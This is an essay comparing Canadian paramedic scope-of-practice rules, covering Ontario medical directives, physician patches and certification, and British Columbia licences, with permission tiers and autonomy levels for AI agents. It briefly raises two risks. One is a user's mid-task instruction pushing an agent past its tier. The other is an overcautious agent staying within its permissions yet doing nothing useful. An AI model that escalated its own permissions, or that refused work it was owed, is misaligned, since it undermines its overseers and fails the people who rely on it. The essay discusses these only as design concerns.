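# Canadian Paramedic Scope of Practice as a Model for AI Agent Permissions, and Its Limits

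## The four paramedic levels and what an agent permission is

Paramedics in Canada work at four levels, and each higher level permits more medical acts. Provinces set the levels, schools train people for them, and in Ontario a physician must also authorize each paramedic. Companies that build or use AI agents face a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI model, the software that runs it, and tools that let it take actions such as sending email or changing files. Someone has to decide which actions the agent may take, which need a person's approval, and what evidence would justify allowing more actions. Can the way Canada widens a paramedic's authority guide those decisions?

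In Canada, a health worker's scope of practice is the set of acts they may perform. Some of these are controlled acts, medical acts such as injecting a drug that the law reserves for authorized people because they can cause harm. A physician can authorize someone else to perform a controlled act, which is called delegation. The medical director is the physician who authorizes and oversees the paramedics in a region or service.

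Training alone does not give a paramedic authority. The Paramedic Association of Canada's *National Occupational Competency Profile for Paramedics* (2011) states in a footnote that a graduate who has learned a controlled act may not perform it without "formal, defined medical control, or appropriate regulatory approval." These two conditions correspond roughly to the arrangements in Ontario, where the authority comes from a physician, and in the western provinces, where it comes with the licence.

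### The four levels

The 2011 profile was the national description of paramedic work for more than a decade. The Canadian Organization of Paramedic Regulators (COPR), whose members are provincial regulators, replaced it with a set of documents called the Pan-Canadian Essential Regulatory Requirements (PERRs). COPR began work on the PERRs in 2021, published them in 2023 and revised them in 2024. The *Pan-Canadian Essential Regulatory Requirements Introduction* (2023) distinguishes the four levels by education and by the patients each serves.

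An emergency medical responder (EMR) has basic training in resuscitation and patient assessment and may work at public events or in remote places. The entry skills in COPR's *Canadian Paramedic Competence Framework for the Emergency Medical Responder* (2024) include shocking the heart with an automated defibrillator, pushing air into the lungs with a hand-squeezed bag, and stopping bleeding with a tourniquet.

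A primary care paramedic (PCP) has education specific to paramedicine and provides basic life support in many settings. The Paramedic Association of Canada lists inserting an intravenous line and giving certain medications as examples of controlled or delegated acts at this level. According to the same 2011 profile, PCPs were the largest group among Canada's more than 30,000 paramedics.

An advanced care paramedic (ACP) builds on PCP education and provides advanced life support to patients with complex conditions. The Saskatchewan College of Paramedics' *Competency Framework Advanced Care Paramedic (ACP)* (2026), a provincial adaptation of PERRs, lists placing an airway device in the windpipe, cardioversion (an electric shock that restores a normal heart rhythm) and needle thoracostomy (pushing a needle through the chest wall to release trapped air).

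A critical care paramedic (CCP) builds on PCP and ACP education and looks after the sickest patients, often for long periods while transporting them. COPR's *Canadian Paramedic Competence Framework for the Critical Care Paramedic* (2023) includes running a mechanical ventilator, giving blood products and maintaining a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body.

The lists often assign different parts of the same treatment to different levels. The EMR list includes maintaining an intravenous line but not inserting one. A Saskatchewan ACP monitors a blood transfusion, while a CCP administers it under COPR's list. In the Saskatchewan document, the ACP must "describe" mechanical ventilation and the CCP must "provide" it. A level therefore defines both which treatments a person may take part in and what they may do in each.

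These are minimum skills for someone entering the job, and they do not determine what the law allows in any province. COPR expects provinces to differ, and its 2023 framework gives the example of ultrasound, which is within the scope of ACPs and CCPs in Alberta but only of CCPs in Manitoba. Two paramedics with the same title can therefore have different permissions. Employers can narrow these permissions further. ACPs in Saskatchewan may give any drug within about thirty classes, but the health authority or the employer decides which drugs they carry.

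PERRs and the 2011 profile (NOCP) also differ in how they describe competence. *Representing Contemporary Paramedic Practice in Canada* counts 37 general competencies, 233 specific ones and over 1,300 sub-competencies in the 2011 profile. COPR's *A Comparison of PERRs and NOCP* (2024) shows how PERRs condenses them. The 2011 profile broke the skill of speaking appropriately to a patient into identifying communication needs, describing barriers, discussing methods and then adapting. PERRs keeps only adapting, on the view that the earlier steps are part of it. This makes the document shorter but presumably leaves more to the judgment of whoever assesses the candidate.

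The 2011 profile also specified where a student had to demonstrate each skill. For some skills, an academic understanding was enough. Students had to demonstrate others in a simulated setting, a clinical setting such as a hospital, or a field placement with a paramedic service, although high-fidelity simulation could sometimes replace the last two. To be proficient, a student had to perform the skill more than once, without help, accurately and in good time.

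The changeover is gradual. COPR's *Pan-Canadian Essential Regulatory Requirements* schedules national examinations to move to the new framework in November 2025 for EMRs, spring 2026 for PCPs and 2027 for ACPs. COPR runs no entry examination for CCPs. Schools have kept older material in the meantime. In September 2025, the *PCP Program Handbook* from JIBC, a training institute in British Columbia, still had an appendix of PCP medications based on the 2011 profile.

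### Why the levels are not one ladder

The 2011 profile described each of the four levels as one that "incorporates and exceeds the competencies of the previous level." This is roughly true of the skills, but careers only partly follow the same order. COPR requires PCP education before ACP education, and both before CCP education, but notes that EMR education is more general and usually isn't part of the path to becoming a PCP. In some jurisdictions, EMRs do not count as paramedics at all.

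The Paramedic Association of Canada's 2015 *National Occupational Competency Profile for Emergency Medical Responders* makes the reasons clearer. The association found that most EMR courses were short classroom sessions, usually without a practical placement, and that many graduates had "little appreciation of the limits of their knowledge and skills." Only five provinces then regulated EMRs: British Columbia, Alberta, Saskatchewan, Manitoba and Newfoundland. Ontario's regulation has only three levels, PCP, ACP and CCP.

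The same 2015 document describes a plan for 2025, approved by the association's board, to replace the four levels with two stand-alone designations, EMR and a single Paramedic designation covering PCPs, ACPs and CCPs. Regulators did not adopt this plan. PERRs kept all four levels, with a separate framework for each, and Saskatchewan's regulator issued its new ACP framework in 2026.

The association's merger went through for competencies but stalled for licensing, which determines what paramedics are permitted to do. In 2024 the association and CSA Group, a standards organization, completed a National Competency Framework for Paramedics with one set of competencies for every paramedic. *Representing Contemporary Paramedic Practice in Canada* (2024) explains that the framework leaves out EMRs because the 2015 profile already covered them, and that scope of practice is treated separately. All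 paramedics are expected to share the same competencies but apply them differently according to clinical scope, context and jurisdiction. Canada thus has one document for what paramedics have in common and another for how they differ by level.

### Agents, tool calls and permissions

The basic terms for AI agents are newer and less settled than those for paramedics. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and act within an environment. Tools are the software an agent uses to act, such as a web browser, a program that runs code, or a database connection.

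Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer its customers, and a customer asks for a refund. The model receives the customer's message along with a list of the tools it can use. It produces a short structured request, known as a tool call, that names the refund tool, the order number and the amount. No money has moved yet, because a model by itself only produces output. The surrounding program reads the request and either carries it out, holds it for a member of staff, or rejects it. The program returns the outcome to the model as further input, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished.

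A permission is a rule that the surrounding program applies to an agent's requests. A permission tier is a defined set of actions an agent may take, with the human approval each one needs. In the shop, a narrow tier might let the agent only look up orders. A wider tier might let it issue small refunds alone and larger ones with a manager's approval. Promotion moves the agent to a wider tier and demotion to a narrower one. Engineers routinely let a program read a database without letting it write to it, which is similar to letting a paramedic maintain an intravenous line but not insert one.

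A program can block an agent's tool call before it runs, whereas a PCP who attempted an ACP's procedure could often physically do it and would face the consequences afterwards. The block is only as precise as the tools, however. A refund tool does one thing, but a tool that runs any code the model writes can do many things that nobody thought to list.

### Capability, permission and autonomy

Capability is what an agent can do, permission is what it may do, and autonomy is how much it does without being asked or checked. People who discuss powerful agents often conflate the three. Paramedicine routinely separates capability from permission. A newly trained ACP who still lacks authorization, for example, has the capability but not the permission. PERRs also tells paramedics to stay within both the regulator's scope of practice and their personal level of competence, so either limit can rule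 out an act.

Feng and colleagues focus on autonomy, which they define as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement." The word "designed" matters because they treat autonomy as the developer's choice, not an automatic result of a better model. They distinguish it from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it would have high autonomy if it ran in the background all day with nobody watching. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping for feedback has high agency and low autonomy.

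To show that autonomy can vary on its own, they change only the user's role. The model, tools and environment stay the same, and so does the request, which is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summaries and code while the user does the research | Direct the whole workflow |
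| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on the tasks the user hands over | Edit the plan or take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for preferences and direction | Comment, pause the work, request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or reaches a consequential step | Approve or reject |
| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report | Read the activity log or switch the agent off |

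The fourth level is close to how many people imagine a safe agent, with a human signing off on whatever matters. Feng and colleagues see two weak points in it. Users who approve request after request may stop reading them, and the agent may not reliably recognize which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

Their scheme gives no procedure for deciding which level an agent should have. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Separating Capability from Permission* and offer a procedure. They work at ExxonMobil and wrote for the people there who review AI projects. They rate each system's capability from C1, for a model that returns a result when called, to C5, for a system that could run a whole operation independently. They rate its permission, which they call the allowed autonomy level, from A1 to A5. At A1 an agent acts only when a person invokes it. At A2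 it gives advice. At A3 it acts under supervision, with a safeguard such as approval or a way to reverse the step. At A4 it pursues a goal within limits that people set beforehand, and nobody approves individual steps. At A5 people set only the policy.

Reviewers start with the system's capability level, which limits its permission level. A C3 system, for example, can have A3 at most. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable, and choose a lower level if it is not. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, they send the system back for redesign.

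Two systems in use at the company illustrate the method. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Zheng and colleagues rate it C4 because it can break the goal "find and fix" into steps and coordinate several smaller agents to carry them out. They limit it to A3 because a bad repair could corrupt other data downstream. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. They rate it C3 but limit it to giving advice, at A2, because an engineer cannot undo a wrong equipment size once the equipment is down the well. In both cases permission is one level below capability. The permission level depends on how easily someone can check the agent's output and reverse its actions, and a more capable model would not make either easier. This evidence is thin because the same organization built the systems, rated them and reported on them. The paper also leaves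 for later work how much such ratings vary between applications.

The two papers disagree about weak systems. Feng and colleagues would let a limited agent run unsupervised on a narrow task. Zheng and colleagues' table caps a C1 system at A1, although elsewhere they allow that a less capable system might have more freedom within a tightly constrained scope. Canadian practice fits Feng's view better. EMRs have the shortest list of acts, yet in some communities an EMR may be the only provider of emergency medical services, according to the 2011 profile. CCPs have the longest list, and COPR expects them to work autonomously, partly because few other health workers are near enough to help. Paramedics at both levels may work alone, and the distance to the next clinician explains much of this. An agent's permission tier therefore needs one setting for which actions it includes and another for how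 much approval each action needs.

Neither paper's levels would mean much to an outsider without some way to verify them. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A third party, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would issue them. The developer would submit a working agent along with an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The third party would run private tests before issuing a certificate. Each certificate would cover one particular combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. If the developer changed any of these, the certificate could lapse and need renewal, perhaps by a faster route for minor updates. A paramedic's certification differs because it attaches to a person, who is still the same person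 after a refresher course.

The proposed test is less convincing than the certificate. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no human help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the evaluator gradually adds help, such as approvals, until the agent passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level. But an agent can fail an unaided run either because it is not good enough or because its developer built it to stop and wait for approval, and the success rate is the same in both cases. The evaluator would have to use the record of what the agent asked for to determine the reason. If that record is ambiguous, the test ends up measuring capability, which is the confusion the scheme was meant to remove.

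## Ontario: a physician authorizes each paramedic

In Ontario, provincial law lists the controlled acts that each level of paramedic may perform, but a particular physician, the medical director, must also authorize each paramedic and can withdraw that authorization. Paramedics follow standing written orders called medical directives, and sometimes also need a physician's approval by phone. All of these layers apply when a primary care paramedic (PCP) starts an intravenous line (IV).

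### Three schedules of acts

The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 257/00* (2000), a regulation under the province's Ambulance Act, sets the qualifications for PCPs, ACPs and CCPs in section 8. A PCP must qualify for basic ambulance work and hold a medical director's authorization to perform the controlled acts listed in Schedule 1. An ACP must first qualify as a PCP, then complete an approved training program, pass an examination and obtain authorization for the acts in Schedule 2. A CCP must first qualify as an ACP and then meet the same requirements for Schedule 3. Because authorization is part of the legal definition of each level, a graduate who has passed every course but has no medical director's authorization is not yet a PCP in law.

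| Schedule | Who may perform the acts | Acts include |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PCP | Giving six named drugs, such as epinephrine and nitroglycerin; using a semi-automated defibrillator |
| 2 | ACP, or a PCP with specific authorization | Giving other approved drugs; intravenous therapy through a peripheral vein, such as one in the arm; placing a breathing tube in the windpipe |
| 3 | CCP, or an ACP with specific authorization | Running a mechanical ventilator; giving blood products; managing chest tubes |

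Intravenous therapy is in Schedule 2, so by default it belongs to ACPs. But a medical director may authorize a PCP to perform one or more Schedule 2 acts, and an ACP to perform one or more from Schedule 3. A physician can thus add a single act without moving the paramedic to a higher level. Medical directors can authorize acts only one schedule up, so none could authorize a PCP to run a mechanical ventilator.

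Ordinary PCP work now seems to depend on this power. Naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose, is not among the six drugs in Schedule 1, yet every PCP has a standard directive for opioid toxicity. Schedule 2 covers any other drug that a ministry official approves on a medical director's recommendation, and PCPs presumably give naloxone on that basis. The first two schedules have not changed since 2000. The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 251/25* (2025) amended the rules on driver's licences and response times in November 2025 but did not change section 8 or any of the three schedules.

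During a declared province-wide emergency, and for six months afterwards, a new ACP does not need to have passed the examination. The government added this waiver in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, along with others that let paramedic students and recent graduates do basic ambulance work. Haddad (2020), in *Ontario Regulation 257/00 Amendments under the Ambulance Act*, told ambulance services that the changes would help them keep enough staff. The new ACP still has to complete the training program and obtain a medical director's authorization, and the director's own assessment matters more without the examination.

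### The medical director's licence

A hospital designated by the health minister runs each base hospital program and appoints a physician as medical director. The program delegates controlled acts to paramedics, gives medical advice, checks the quality of care and provides the education paramedics need to keep their authorization.

*Medical Direction*, from the Regional Paramedic Program for Eastern Ontario (RPPEO), describes the physician's duties. RPPEO is the region's base hospital program. Its medical director delegates to paramedics under their own medical licence, so they must follow the policy of the College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario, which regulates doctors. The college requires a delegating physician to write directives, to make sure that each person has the knowledge, skill and judgment for the act, and to supervise and evaluate how they perform it. The physician remains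 responsible for the act. Each paramedic in the region has a certification letter listing their authorizations, and RPPEO reviews each paramedic's care every year.

Ontario's system goes further than the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose for agents, because a medical director remains answerable for what paramedics do with their authority after certifying them. The closest equivalent for an agent would be a named person who grants it a tool and is accountable every time the agent uses it.

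### What a directive contains

Paramedics give most treatments by following medical directives, so they do not phone a physician first. The current directives for PCPs and ACPs are in version 5.4 of the Ontario Ministry of Health's *Advanced Life Support Patient Care Standards* (2025), which took effect on June 2, 2025. CCPs and flight paramedics follow directives from the medical directors at Ornge, the province's air ambulance service.

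Every directive has the same five parts. The PCP directive for intravenous access and fluids fills them in as follows.

| Part | Purpose | In the PCP intravenous directive |
|---|---|---|
| Indications | The problem the directive applies to | An actual or potential need for intravenous drugs or fluid |
| Conditions | What must be true of the patient | Age 2 or over; for a fluid bolus (a large volume given quickly), low blood pressure as well |
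| Contraindications | What rules the treatment out | A suspected fracture between the insertion site and the trunk; for a bolus, too much fluid in the body already |
| Treatment | The procedure or dose | Insert the line; run fluid slowly, or give a bolus of 20 ml per kilogram up to 2,000 ml |
| Clinical considerations | Advice on doing it properly | Consider equipment that limits the flow for children under 12 |

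The treatment part also requires a PCP giving a bolus to reassess a child under 12 after every 100 ml and a patient 12 or older after every 250 ml.

The directives often tell paramedics to "consider" a treatment. By the Ontario Ministry of Health's definition, this means the paramedic must start the treatment once the indications appear, unless there is a strong clinical reason or other extenuating circumstance not to. A paramedic who withholds the treatment must record the justification. Paramedics may also depart from the standards when following them would be unjustified, impossible or imprudent, for example with a trapped patient, but they must record why.

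A directive creates a duty as well as a permission. Permission tiers for agents usually create only the permission. A tier can stop a shop's agent from issuing refunds above a certain amount, but it does not require the agent to issue refunds that customers are owed. Someone has to specify that duty separately, or a cautious agent could stay within its permissions and be useless.

### Optional acts and the intravenous line

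Core directives are the standard set for each paramedic level. Auxiliary directives are optional, and a medical director may delegate one only after agreeing on it with the paramedics' ambulance service. Intravenous therapy is a core directive for ACPs but an auxiliary one for PCPs, so whether a PCP may start an IV depends partly on where they work.

The Southwest Ontario Regional Base Hospital Program's policy *Auxiliary Medical Directives* (2011, last revised in 2020) describes how a paramedic service adopts an auxiliary directive. The program and the employer decide together whether the service needs the directive. The medical director approves the training. The employer's own instructors may deliver it, and the program can audit them. When a paramedic completes the training, the program adds the directive to their electronic certificate. The employer doesn't have to train every paramedic,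 but those who are authorized must use the directive, or at least try to, when a patient needs it.

A paramedic's authorization depends partly on the service they work for. The southwest program accepts auxiliary certifications from elsewhere in Ontario, but a PCP who moves to a service that has not adopted the directive is no longer authorized to use it there, however skilled they are. The same rule would make sense for an agent that moves from a customer's test system to the live one, where the agent's employer may not want it to use every tool it handled well in testing.

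The ministry distinguishes two authorizations for intravenous lines. Under "PCP Assist IV", a PCP inserts the line at an ACP's request and under the ACP's direct supervision, and the ACP gives all the fluid and drugs. Under "PCP Autonomous IV", a PCP decides to insert the line, does so alone, and may give intravenous treatments that the directives allow. A committee of the province's base hospital physicians sets the requirements for both.

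Assist IV is closed to newcomers, but those who already hold it may keep using it. A PCP who holds it can't start a line when no ACP is there, which limits its practical use. It divides the act in the opposite way from the national EMR list, which includes maintaining a line but not inserting one. Under Assist IV, the less qualified person does the delicate work of inserting the line, and the more qualified person decides whether it is necessary and what goes through it. An agent could similarly prepare a database change for an engineer who decides whether to run it.

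Autonomous IV affects what a PCP may do under other directives. Under a separate auxiliary directive, a PCP who holds it may give a fluid bolus to an adult in cardiogenic shock, in which the heart is too weak to pump enough blood. Another auxiliary directive covers tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding after an injury. A PCP authorized for that directive may inject the drug into a muscle, but needs Autonomous IV to give it through a vein. Adding one authorization can therefore change what several others permit, so anyone granting it has to look at the whole set. The same problem arises when an agent that can already read private files gains the ability to send email.

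Some optional acts depend on events instead of employers. Special event directives for minor problems such as headaches apply for limited periods when a mass gathering could strain the local health system. A COVID-19 directive added in April 2020 lets paramedics leave some patients at home, but only while the pandemic is straining the community's resources and only after a physician approves. Other permissions are limited to a few individuals. When version 5.4 took effect, only paramedics who had taken part in a study of the technique were authorized to shock a heart with two defibrillators in quick sequence in eastern Ontario, according to RPPEO's *ALS PCS v5.4 comes into force June 2, 2025*.

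### The patch

A patch is a call that brings a physician into a paramedic's decision at the scene. A paramedic must patch when a directive contains a mandatory patch point, when a patient falls outside the directives and might benefit from a physician's direction, or when the paramedic thinks the situation calls for medical advice. RPPEO trains and authorizes emergency physicians to take these calls and monitors their quality each year.

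The PCP intravenous directive has one mandatory patch point. A PCP with Autonomous IV needs a physician's authorization to give a fluid bolus to a child aged 2 to 11 who has low blood pressure and suspected diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood. The PCP may insert the line in such a child without calling, and may also give the bolus without calling if the low blood pressure has another cause.

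Whether a paramedic needs approval thus depends on the particular combination of patient and treatment. Similarly narrow rules would be useful for agents because people would receive fewer approval requests and be less likely to approve them unread. For instance, a shop could require a manager's approval only for refunds to a bank card other than the one used for the purchase. Someone would still have to identify the dangerous combination beforehand.

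If the physician can't be reached, the paramedic may go ahead without authorization, but only if they have made reasonable attempts to call, the patient needs a critical and potentially life-saving treatment, and the paramedic thinks the treatment would otherwise apply. They must report the failed patch to the base hospital program. A PCP with no phone signal could therefore give the bolus to a child whose life seemed to depend on it, but would have to keep trying to call if the child could safely wait.

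Designers of agents also have to decide what happens when an approver is asleep or doesn't answer. In Ontario the treatment normally waits, and the exception for emergencies relies on the judgment of the paramedic who wants to act. That is a weakness, but the compulsory report afterwards lets the base hospital program check that judgment and see how often paramedics fail to reach a physician.

A physician on the phone cannot widen a paramedic's scope. If the physician tells a PCP to manage a chest tube, which is a Schedule 3 act, the PCP must explain that they cannot comply because it exceeds their scope, and should then ask for an alternative. The physician is more senior and more knowledgeable, but the call is for deciding how to use an existing authorization. Similarly, a convincing instruction from a user in the middle of a task should not move an AI agent to a wider permission tier.

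### How an optional act becomes standard

Medical directives change far more often than the regulation. Section 11 of the regulation refers to the standards as the ministry may amend them "from time to time", so the ministry can revise a directive without a new regulation. The Government of Ontario's *Patient care documents by reference* (2026) lists the versions in force and notes that each new version replaces the last.

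The version history shows how an act can spread. On May 1, 2018, version 4.5 added auxiliary directives for analgesia, or pain relief, and for putting a displaced breathing tube back into an opening in the neck. Version 4.6 moved both to the core set on September 3, 2019. By then every ambulance service in the province was using the directives that version 4.6 moved, according to the Ontario Ministry of Health's *Proposed changes to the paramedic practice standards* (2026).

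The ministry said it made the move because services used the directives so widely. Universal use is decent evidence that services could train people and fit the act into their work, but weaker evidence that patients did better. A series of Ontario studies called OPALS examined whether advanced acts in general improved patient outcomes. Not every optional act follows the same path, and the PCP intravenous directive is still auxiliary in 2026.

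Even so, this is a sensible way to introduce a new permission. Services that want the act and can train people for it go first, and the rest of the province can learn from them before it becomes standard. A company could similarly let a few teams give their agents a new tool before adding it to everyone's permission tier, ideally considering the results as well as the number of teams using it.

The time between a decision and its effect varies. The ministry posted a draft of version 4.6 on August 14, 2019, took comments until August 30 and put it into force on September 3. The Ontario Ministry of Health (2019) called that version a partial update and said paramedic chiefs, base hospital physicians and others had helped with the revisions. Version 5.4 came out in April 2025 and took effect in June, and RPPEO told its paramedics to study the changes before then.

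On January 10, 2024, the ministry issued version 5.2.1 of the directives, effective that day, to correct the doses of two drugs for children exposed to nerve agents. All paramedics at a given level work from the same directives, so both errors and corrections can reach the whole province. Unlike a revised directive, a model update changes the agent that has to follow the rules.

### Version 5.5 is still a draft

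The next version had not taken effect by early December 2026. The Ontario Ministry of Health posted it for consultation on August 28, 2026, with comments due by September 27. In mid-November, the ministry still listed its start date as "TBD". In December, the *Medical Directive Pocketbooks* page of CEPCP, another base hospital program, still listed version 5.4 as current.

The draft version 5.5 of the Ontario Ministry of Health's *Advanced Life Support Patient Care Standards* (2025) would extend more ACP acts to PCPs. It adds PCP auxiliary directives for narcotic pain relief, combative patients and seizures. ACPs already have core directives for combative patients and seizures. For these conditions, PCPs now have only a directive on which patients they may leave at home after a seizure has ended. The draft leaves the two intravenous authorizations unchanged, including the closed one.

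The draft would change patching more. Paramedics would have to repeat back every order or authorization they receive, which guards against mishearing. Regions could add their own patch points. The draft also says paramedics "shall not" perform treatments beyond their scope, and it refers to their "authorized" scope. That wording seems to cover both a PCP who has never received an intravenous authorization and one whom a physician asks to perform a CCP's act.

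Version 5.4 limits the emergency exception to a critical, potentially life-saving treatment. The draft would allow one that is "time-sensitive, critical, or potentially life-saving", so a treatment might qualify just by being urgent. But the paramedic would also have to judge that the physician would have authorized the request. It is hard to tell whether these changes would make paramedics more or less likely to act alone.

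### Getting certified and staying certified

A medical director certifies only people who work or volunteer for an ambulance service. Applicants list every certification they have held in the past ten years, along with any deactivation or decertification, and allow the program to ask other employers and physicians about their work. They must then pass the program's evaluation, which may include a test of knowledge and skills, practice scenarios and an interview with the medical director.

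Paramedics who pass receive a restricted certificate at first. During consolidation, they may work only with another paramedic of the same or a higher level. Consolidation lasts at least 36 hours (three twelve-hour shifts) for a PCP and at least 168 hours (fourteen shifts) for an ACP or CCP. The medical director may extend it, or impose it again after a long absence or a mistake. Certified paramedics who move to another region at the same level are evaluated there, but the standards do not automatically require consolidation.

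After that, every paramedic has to meet the following requirements:

- No absence from patient care may exceed 90 consecutive days.
- Each year the paramedic must care for at least ten patients who need care at the paramedic's level. If that isn't possible, the medical director may accept other experience, such as simulations or hospital placements.
- The paramedic must complete at least one evaluation a year.
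- The paramedic must complete 8 hours of education a year as a PCP, 24 as an ACP or 72 as a CCP. The figures for flight paramedics are 12 hours for a PCP and 72 for an ACP.

The medical director may also judge competence from chart audits, observation in the field and recordings or records of patches.

Ten patients a year is a low threshold, and it applies to the level as a whole, so an ACP could meet it without placing a breathing tube. The annual evaluation might show that the skill has faded, but the standards do not require it to test every act. Anyone borrowing this rule for agents should probably count how often an agent has used each tool, because a long record of looking up orders is little evidence of how it handles refunds.

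### Mistakes and the loss of authority

The ministry sorts mistakes by their effect on the patient. A minor mistake may have delayed care or lengthened recovery, but did not make the patient's condition worse. A major mistake harmed or could have harmed the patient, but did not potentially threaten life, limb or function. A critical mistake is one that did, or any act performed without authorization, whatever the result. A PCP who starts an intravenous line without authorization has therefore made a critical mistake, even if they place it perfectly.

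Under Ontario's approach, an agent's unauthorized action would count among the worst failures even if it succeeded, because the next one might not. This is stricter than the way people often judge software. If an agent were scored only on whether it finished the task, the same action would count as a success.

The base hospital program reports minor mistakes to the paramedic and the employer in summaries sent twice a year. Major, critical or repeated minor mistakes lead to written notice as soon as possible, and the medical director considers what to do. One option is remediation, a written plan that names the problem, the remedy and a deadline.

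Another is deactivation, the temporary withdrawal of the paramedic's certification. A medical director can do this without anyone else's agreement. The grounds include mistakes in patient care, failing remediation, falsifying documents, ignoring the program's questions about an incident and missing the yearly requirements. The medical director must send a brief written reason to the paramedic, the employer, ministry officials and every other base hospital program in Ontario. Remediation and reactivation may take no more than 90 days, after which the medical director either restores the certification or moves to end it.

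Paramedics can work for more than one service, so without the notice to other programs, someone who lost their authorization in one region could keep working in another. Companies that use the same AI agent have a similar reason to share information, since a fault that one discovers may affect them all.

Decertification, the lasting withdrawal of authorization, is automatic when a paramedic no longer works or volunteers for an ambulance service. In every other case, the medical director must first obtain a written recommendation from a review committee, unless the paramedic waives this in writing. Another base hospital program runs the committee, which consists of that program's manager, its medical director, and two paramedics of at least the same level as the one under review. The paramedic under review chooses one of these two from a list of eligible people, and neither may have ties to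 either side.

Both sides make written submissions and may respond to each other's. If everyone uses the full time allowed, the process takes about 60 business days. The committee must agree on its recommendation by consensus, and nobody can appeal it. But the medical director does not have to follow it, so the final decision remains with the physician who wanted to decertify the paramedic. The committee is a fairly modest safeguard because it can only make that physician hear an outside opinion.

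One physician can therefore stop a paramedic quickly, while permanently ending the certification takes longer and involves outsiders. Similarly, an operator who suspects a problem with an AI agent should be able to narrow its permissions immediately, before proving the problem exists. An agent has no career to protect, so the slower stage would mainly serve people who rely on the agent and want to know whether the fault was real.

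### Enforcing the 90-day rule in eastern Ontario

A requirement in the standards does not guarantee that anyone checks it. In *90 Day Patient Care Standard Process Changes Effective Feb 1, 2026* (2026), RPPEO, the eastern program, acknowledged that it had applied the 90-day rule inconsistently and out of step with other regions, and announced that it would begin enforcing the rule in stages.

RPPEO set every paramedic's count to zero on February 1, 2026, and began checking the records every 30 days. From April it emailed anyone who had gone 60 days without documented patient care and copied their employer. From May it told those who had reached 90 days that they had 90 more days to comply. From July it sent a final notice to those at 150 days. From August it would deactivate anyone who reached 181 days. The extra 90 days are a temporary concession, but for now the region's working limit is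 twice the provincial one.

Paramedics document their recent patient care with ambulance call reports, the records they complete for each patient, and only care for 911 patients counts. RPPEO notes in an appendix that the provincial standard allows no substitute for recent patient care under the 90-day rule. For the ten-patient rule, however, the medical director accepted an online learning module as an alternative in the 2025–26 certification year. RPPEO is now examining whether good evidence supports allowing such alternatives.

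Paramedics who lose their certification this way may have done nothing wrong, and many are presumably on long leave or in jobs with little patient contact. To return, they need their employer to request reactivation, and they go through a review of their past care and a return-to-practice process before showing that they are competent. The rule is easy to check, and nobody has to prove that a skill has deteriorated. An idle agent does not lose skills in the same way, but the websites and software it uses may change in 90 days, so testing it before it resumes work could still be worthwhile.

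### Who should oversee paramedics?

A paper from the County of Renfrew, in eastern Ontario, mainly criticizes variation between regions. The county argues that oversight through base hospitals and local services causes this variation, as well as uneven accountability and authorizations that are hard to carry from place to place. It contrasts Ontario's paramedics with the province's nurses, midwives and respiratory therapists, who have their own regulatory colleges, and with paramedics in Alberta, Saskatchewan and Nova Scotia, who already have theirs.

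The CUPE Ambulance Committee of Ontario, a union committee representing about 8,000 paramedics and communications officers, opposes creating a college. Its *Paramedics need a real solution to growing workforce crisis* (January 2026) argued that paramedics already have extensive oversight and that a college would burden them with fees while doing nothing about staff shortages. The province consulted on the idea in 2016 and did not go ahead.

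RPPEO's admission about the 90-day rule supports the county's complaint, since paramedics under the same provincial standard faced different enforcement depending on where they worked. A college could set one policy for the whole province, but it would still need someone to review the call reports.

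## Western provinces: authority held in the licence

In British Columbia, a paramedic's authority to perform medical acts comes from a provincial licence, and no physician has to delegate it. For example, a PCP in Ontario needs a medical director's specific authorization to start an intravenous (IV) line, but in British Columbia this is part of the ordinary PCP licence. A PCP who changes employers keeps the authority, although the new employer may choose not to let them use it.

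### British Columbia's six licences

The B.C. government's *Emergency Medical Assistants Regulation* (2010) uses "emergency medical assistant" for anyone who holds one of six categories of licence. Four of these are the national levels. The other two are for first responders, who are typically firefighters, and for infant transport teams, who care for high-risk mothers, newborns and children. A person can hold only one category at a time. The numbers below come from the B.C. government's *Emergency Medical Assistants Licensing Branch* (2025).

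| Licence | Holders, January 2025 | The licence includes | An endorsement can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| First responder | 7,290 | CPR, oxygen, automated defibrillation | Drugs that reverse an opioid overdose |
| EMR | 4,066 | Transport, treating soft tissue injuries | Maintaining an IV that carries no drugs |
| PCP | 4,798 | Starting an IV in a peripheral vein | Opioid pain relief, placing a breathing tube in the windpipe |
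| ACP | 837 | Cardioversion, sedatives | Blood products, managing chest tubes |
| CCP | 136 | Inserting chest tubes, managing a ventilator | Nothing |
| Infant transport team | 19 | Ventilation, lines through the umbilical vein | Nothing |

An endorsement adds a service to one person's licence. The province's EMA Licensing Board grants it after the person passes an approved examination, completes recognized training, or does both. Each level from first responder to CCP includes everything the level below could gain by endorsement, so an ACP needs no endorsement to perform an act that a PCP can add by endorsement. Infant transport teams branch off from this sequence after PCP. They may ventilate patients and give blood, but they may not perform all the acts permitted to an ACP.

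The board can choose only from a list in the regulation, and the lists sometimes divide a treatment in surprising ways. A PCP's licence covers starting and maintaining an IV, but a PCP needs an endorsement to give isotonic crystalloid solutions, the salt-based fluids that often run through one. A PCP without that endorsement apparently could not give a fluid bolus through a line they had just inserted.

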